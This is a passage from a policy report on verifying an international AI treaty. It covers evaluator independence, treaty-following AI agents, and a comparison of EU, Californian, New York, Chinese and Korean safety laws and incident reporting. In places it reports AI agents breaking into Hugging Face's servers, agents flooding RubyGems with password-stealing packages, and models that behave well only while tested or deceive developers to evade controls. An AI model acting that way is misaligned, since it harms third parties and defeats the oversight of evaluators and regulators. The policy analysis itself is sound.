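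Testing models for unexplained improvements is useful when inspectors can see little of the development process. Researchers can't yet predict well how a given change in training will affect a model's abilities, so a surprising score is only a reason to investigate. Scores are even less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested.

Research is hard to check mainly because it can require very few chips. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster of that size.

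However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a big cluster to test its ideas. If all big clusters are under inspection, reviewers can look for undeclared and unpublished training methods. This seems the most promising of the 28, because it checks research at the point where it becomes dangerous and visible. It would not help against a project with its own large hidden data centre.

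Scher also gives high ratings to whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, automated code review and monitoring of models' answers. He estimates that tens of thousands of people do research that might need watching. He guesses that making this research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. Once AI can do the research by itself, a secret project will need only chips and a capable model.

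### Whose word would a rival accept?

Accountants who audit a company must be independent of it, and AI evaluators don't yet meet a comparable standard. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

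Money is less of a problem for METR. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies provide free access and computing credits. It is funded by donations and reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators too. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for this work exist yet.

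An evaluator that works with several leading companies is also an attractive target for spies. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model may know about it, and they discuss it by codename. Attackers still stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

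The next table is a rough judgement of how four kinds of inspector would fare under a treaty between rivals.

| Inspector | Who pays | Competence | Risk to secrets | Would a rival accept its word? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm or non-profit chosen by the company | The company or donors | High in a few organisations | Fairly low | Hardly ever |
| Institute of the company's own government | Taxpayers | High in a few countries | Fairly low | Only if the rival can check the institute |
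| Joint team from both states | Each state pays its own members | Depends on both sides | High | Yes, if its own experts see enough |
| International body | Member states | Has to recruit from a small pool | Medium to high | Perhaps, if it controls the staffing |

A rival state would put the least trust in the inspectors a company would most readily admit. To get around this, a national institute could do the intrusive testing while a joint team chose some of the tests at random and watched the institute carry them out, with protections like the managed access used in chemical plant inspections. The rival's experts would then be judging the institute's honesty, which requires seeing much less of the model than testing it themselves would.

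Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a small precedent for competitors accepting the same evaluator when they took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. All four are American, so the pilot did not test whether a company would admit an evaluator from a rival state.

### AI agents built to obey treaties

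*Treaty-Following AI* suggests building compliance into the AI systems themselves. A government's AI agent would follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty, chosen in advance by the agent's designers. For example, it would refuse an official's order to hack a power grid that the treaty protected. The proposal resembles how some companies already train models to follow a written "constitution".

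This approach might spare rival states from having to monitor every order that a government gives its agents. If each side knew that the other's agents would refuse forbidden orders, the orders could stay secret. The agents could interpret the treaty under the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules, or the treaty could set special rules and name a body to settle disputes. The paper makes its claims conditional on solving several technical and legal problems. It also covers only agents that states deploy, so a treaty on frontier AI would have to extend the idea to companies.

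To rely on such agents, a rival would need evidence for at least four claims:

- The model refuses forbidden instructions, including when someone splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts.
- The model that passed the tests is the one running on the declared chips.
- Nobody has since retrained it or changed the treaty text that it follows.
- The government has no other capable agents on undeclared chips.

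Testers from both sides could check the first claim together, but a model that recognised their tests might obey the treaty only while being tested. Digital fingerprints of the weights and the treaty text could support the second and third claims. Scher warns that it is hard to make chips prove which model they are running, because much of their hardware and software is proprietary, and that training models to refuse forbidden research is not yet reliable. Checking the last claim requires the same search for hidden data centres as checking a limit on training, and a government could break the treaty with just one ordinary agent that the search missed.

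## Does global agreement require the same rules everywhere?

Evaluators inside a company have to compare what they see with rules that vary by jurisdiction. A developer may break EU law by doing something that California law allows. These differences don't by themselves rule out a treaty, because harmonisation (making rules the same or compatible across jurisdictions) can take several forms.

Identical rules are the most demanding form of agreement because each state has to pass the same text and give up the right to change it alone. Each state probably also has to accept a common court, since judges in different countries will otherwise come to interpret the same words differently. The EU's AI Act sets the same rules for 27 countries, but those countries already shared a court and a legislature.

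Under common minimum standards, each state must meet the minimum but can set stricter rules. Civil aviation works this way, and so would the proposed certification of national AI regulators.

Under mutual recognition, a state accepts another's tests or approvals as meeting its own rules, even if the two sets of rules differ. The state needs little new legislation, but its regulator has to rely on foreign officials. The United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but only after each spent years assessing the other's inspectors.

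Shared technical standards are the least demanding option for a state, because governments keep their own laws and agree only on how to measure things, such as the compute used in a training run. Similarly, two countries can have different speed limits but both measure speed in kilometres per hour.

### What the laws require now

The existing laws have a lot in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks from the United States, Europe and industry. All nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. They differ much more in which models and harms they cover.

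| Jurisdiction | Who has the main duties | Reports and deadlines | Who receives them | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Providers of models on the EU market, with the heaviest duties above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Serious incidents "without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
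| California | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with the heaviest duties if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
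| China | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China | Security assessment and registration before launch for services that can influence public opinion; serious network incidents within 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, and fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the cybersecurity law |
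| South Korea | Developers of advanced models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Results of risk management, with no fixed deadline for incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

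The code of practice fills in the details of the AI Act. Companies can sign it voluntarily and follow it to show that they comply with the law. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is final and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act applies only to models that companies develop or operate at least partly in New York, and it makes developers disclose who owns them. SB 53 has neither provision but, unlike the RAISE Act, it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*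 notes that Illinois has since passed a similar law and is the first state to require third-party audits.

China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's 2023 measures mainly cover what a service tells the public. They exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to people in China, so they would largely not apply to a powerful model that a Chinese company used only for its own research.

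South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to the American laws. It requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for responding to safety incidents. But the fine is trivial for a large company, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

### Laws that are still changing

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission's new powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly give Brussels more time.

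California may tighten its AI safety law, SB 53, which did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The governor has ordered officials to recommend amendments, including a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report.

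The US federal government, however, has been trying to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists its attempts up to 29 November. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened some of the states' broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

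None of these actions is a statute, so SB 53 still applies, but Congress could change that. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a later bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

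On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, which probably improves her proposal's chances. But someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

### One model in five places

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, that would take 50,000 H100s about a month. The training compute is five times the EU's threshold and half of California's.

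| Place | What the developer owes for this model |
| --- | --- |
| EU | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model, and supply technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| California | Nothing under SB 53 |
| New York | Nothing under the RAISE Act when it takes effect |
| China | A security assessment and registration before a public launch, if the service can influence public opinion |
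| South Korea | None of the duties for the largest models, though ordinary rules such as labelling AI-generated content may apply |

In Europe, the company could argue that its model, despite its size, doesn't pose a systemic risk. If it ignored its duties, the fine could reach $60 million.

In May 2026, CSIS used data from Epoch AI to count about fifteen models trained with between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and three trained with more. By that count, about five in six of the models with the heaviest European duties fall below California's threshold. The true share is uncertain because many developers keep their training compute secret.

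The company could also cross California's threshold after release. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If the company didn't count this later compute, it could wrongly conclude that the law didn't apply.

If the model breaks into another company's servers and the breach is serious, a developer that has signed the EU's code has five days to report it, but California requires no report. Doubling or tripling the model's training compute would not necessarily change that, as the legal research group LawAI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its recommendations to California. The state's law, SB 53, covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer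 to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the developer has to judge for itself.

The European duty has gaps too. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines and the code add cybersecurity breaches, but neither is legally binding. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a model that a company uses only internally.

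OpenAI's conduct shows how much discretion this leaves to the company. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, which involved both a publicly released model and an internal one. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, so OpenAI may have reported it to officials only after it was public.

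### How common definitions help verification

Under today's rules, European officials can infer very little from a missing report in California, because the law may not have required one. If California and Europe used the same incident categories, they could compare their reports, as the OPCW compares trade figures.

Two regulators can estimate how many incidents neither has heard about, but only if they use common reporting categories. Suppose the EU receives 40 reports in a year about companies that operate in both places, California receives 30, and 24 incidents appear in both sets. The EU has received reports of 24 of California's 30 incidents, or 80%. If it receives reports of 80% of all incidents, its 40 reports imply a total of about 50. The two regulators know of 46 between them, so about four are missing. This estimate assumes that the two sets of reports are independent. A company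 that hides an incident from one regulator will probably hide it from the other too, so the real number of missing incidents is likely to be higher.

The categories should describe events that an outsider could confirm. LawAI suggests requiring reports of theft of unreleased model weights, a model's escape from its developer's controls and autonomous cyberattacks, whether or not anyone is hurt. The federal FRONTIER Act partly does this. The summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists unauthorised access to weights and loss of control as incidents without mentioning injury.

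Regulators also need legal permission to share what they receive. The AI Act lets European officials pass information to their American counterparts. California can share reports with the federal government, but not with other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

A common way of counting compute would settle whether a rule applies to a model. LawAI could not tell from public data whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Governments could keep different thresholds and still require companies to calculate compute in the same way, so that an inspector in one country could check the figure for all of them.

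Test methods matter just as much. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt records a 20% chance of success, while one that allows ten and counts any success records 89%. Both results are correct, but a treaty that restricted models scoring above 50% would restrict this model only under the second method. The parties would have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and whether the company's safeguards are switched on.

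### Who is writing the common standards?

The G7's reporting framework gives companies a common set of questions about how they follow its voluntary code. The OECD launched it in February 2025, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their answers are public and easier to compare than separate safety frameworks, but they describe company practice only in general terms, and nobody checks them. Regulators also can't rely on the framework to learn of an incident within days.

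The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards for many industries. RPC lists six on AI, including guidance on managing risk and on assessing an AI system's effects. The most widely used is probably ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Outside auditors have certified Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, among others, under this standard. A certificate is evidence that a company has procedures and reviews them, but not that a particular model is safe. A treaty on frontier AI would need more specific standards for dangerous abilities and the security of model weights.

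The network of AI security institutes comes closest to working on those. Its founding members in November 2024 included Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China. American, British and Singaporean experts first jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Members later tested models in more languages and tried out AI agents. These exercises are useful mainly for comparing methods. The network can't demand access to a model or stop its release, and its tests have used models that companies had already made openly available.

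China's absence is a serious limitation for a US-China agreement. China does take part in ISO and IEC, so Chinese and American engineers could agree on measurements there. But these bodies usually take years to finish a standard, while governments may need to change a test within months.

### The argument for aligning laws

Supporters of harmonisation worry that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest. A company that wants European customers gains little by moving its headquarters, because the EU's AI Act applies to everyone who sells there. Training and internal use are easier to move beyond the Act's reach. A company could train a dangerous model in a country with no rules and never sell it in Europe, so common minimum standards matter most before a model is released.

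There is little evidence so far of developers relocating to avoid regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in California. But the state's AI safety law, SB 53, requires little that they weren't already doing, so their staying doesn't show how they would react to a limit on training.

Harmonisation would also reduce duplicate work. After a serious incident, a developer may soon have to file separate reports in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, with different deadlines and definitions. Lawyers at OpenAI or Google can handle that, and the American laws exempt smaller developers from most of it, so I suspect the reduction in paperwork would be modest. Repeated safety tests would be a bigger problem, because few experts can run them. If institutes recognised one another's results, those experts could spend the time on tests that nobody has run.

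### The argument against

Researchers don't yet know which safety rules work, so requiring one set worldwide could spread a mistake. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules. It has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

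Regulators can learn from differences between laws. For example, regulators elsewhere can see whether companies can find competent auditors under Illinois's law before copying it. A treaty that required identical rules would remove that opportunity.

New York's RAISE Act shows how aligning one law with another can weaken it. After the legislature passed the act, the state amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Earlier versions also included whistleblower protection and third-party evaluations, but the final law has neither. States don't always adopt the weakest rule, however, since Illinois moved the other way by requiring audits.

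The same danger exists at the federal level. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks the bill would do more harm than good as written because it overrides state laws so broadly. International negotiators would face a similar choice if a government offered to sign a weak treaty on condition that nobody went further.

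Harmonising rules can also spread one bloc's values to others. Under the EU's code, companies should consider large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, both of which the American state laws leave out. China's measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Neither the EU nor the United States would accept that rule, and China would not accept foreign supervision of what its chatbots say about politics. A treaty could leave out these matters and still cover the theft of model weights and AI systems that escape their developers' control, which all these governments have reason to fear.

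CSIS argues that the American and European frameworks developed together, with many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners involved, and doubts that Europe simply exported its rules. Biden's 2023 executive order set the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that most American state bills still use. Yoshua Bengio supported an earlier Californian bill and then led a working group on the EU's code. But the circle of people involved in the two frameworks was fairly small, and CSIS notes that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent. Countries that had no part in writing the standards may reasonably hesitate to adopt them.

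### Could a narrow treaty come first?

States don't need identical laws before they sign a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies what each party's law must achieve and leaves the drafting to national legislatures. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves even more to them, perhaps too much for an agreement under which rivals have to verify each other's compliance.

A narrow AI treaty could begin with incident reporting. It would list a few events that must be reported, set a deadline, name an office in each country to receive reports, and specify which details governments must pass on. It could also define how to count training compute, without setting a limit. Each state would have to give its regulator the power to collect this information, so California and the EU would have compatible reports even if their thresholds and fines still differed.

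Once companies had one system for recording compute and incidents, legislators would have a reason to use the same terms in new laws, so other rules would probably converge over time. New York moved into line with California within months, though no treaty or federal law required it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this the "Sacramento Effect". China and the United States would need a treaty for even partial alignment because, unlike the two states, they don't share a language, a constitution or many of the same lobbyists.

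A narrow treaty could still lock in weak rules. To avoid that, it could let each party set stricter ones, as Trahan's floor would for American states. It could also put the technical definitions in an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty. One draft that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have the parties meet at least once a year to reconsider the compute threshold. Any procedure for updating the definitions would have to be much faster than the one for changing the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals.

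Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by twenty other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU backs it despite American opposition to international regulation. The supporting countries could agree on definitions and exchange reports without waiting for the United States or China. They could also require American and Chinese companies to share information as a condition of market access, but only about models that those companies want to sell there.
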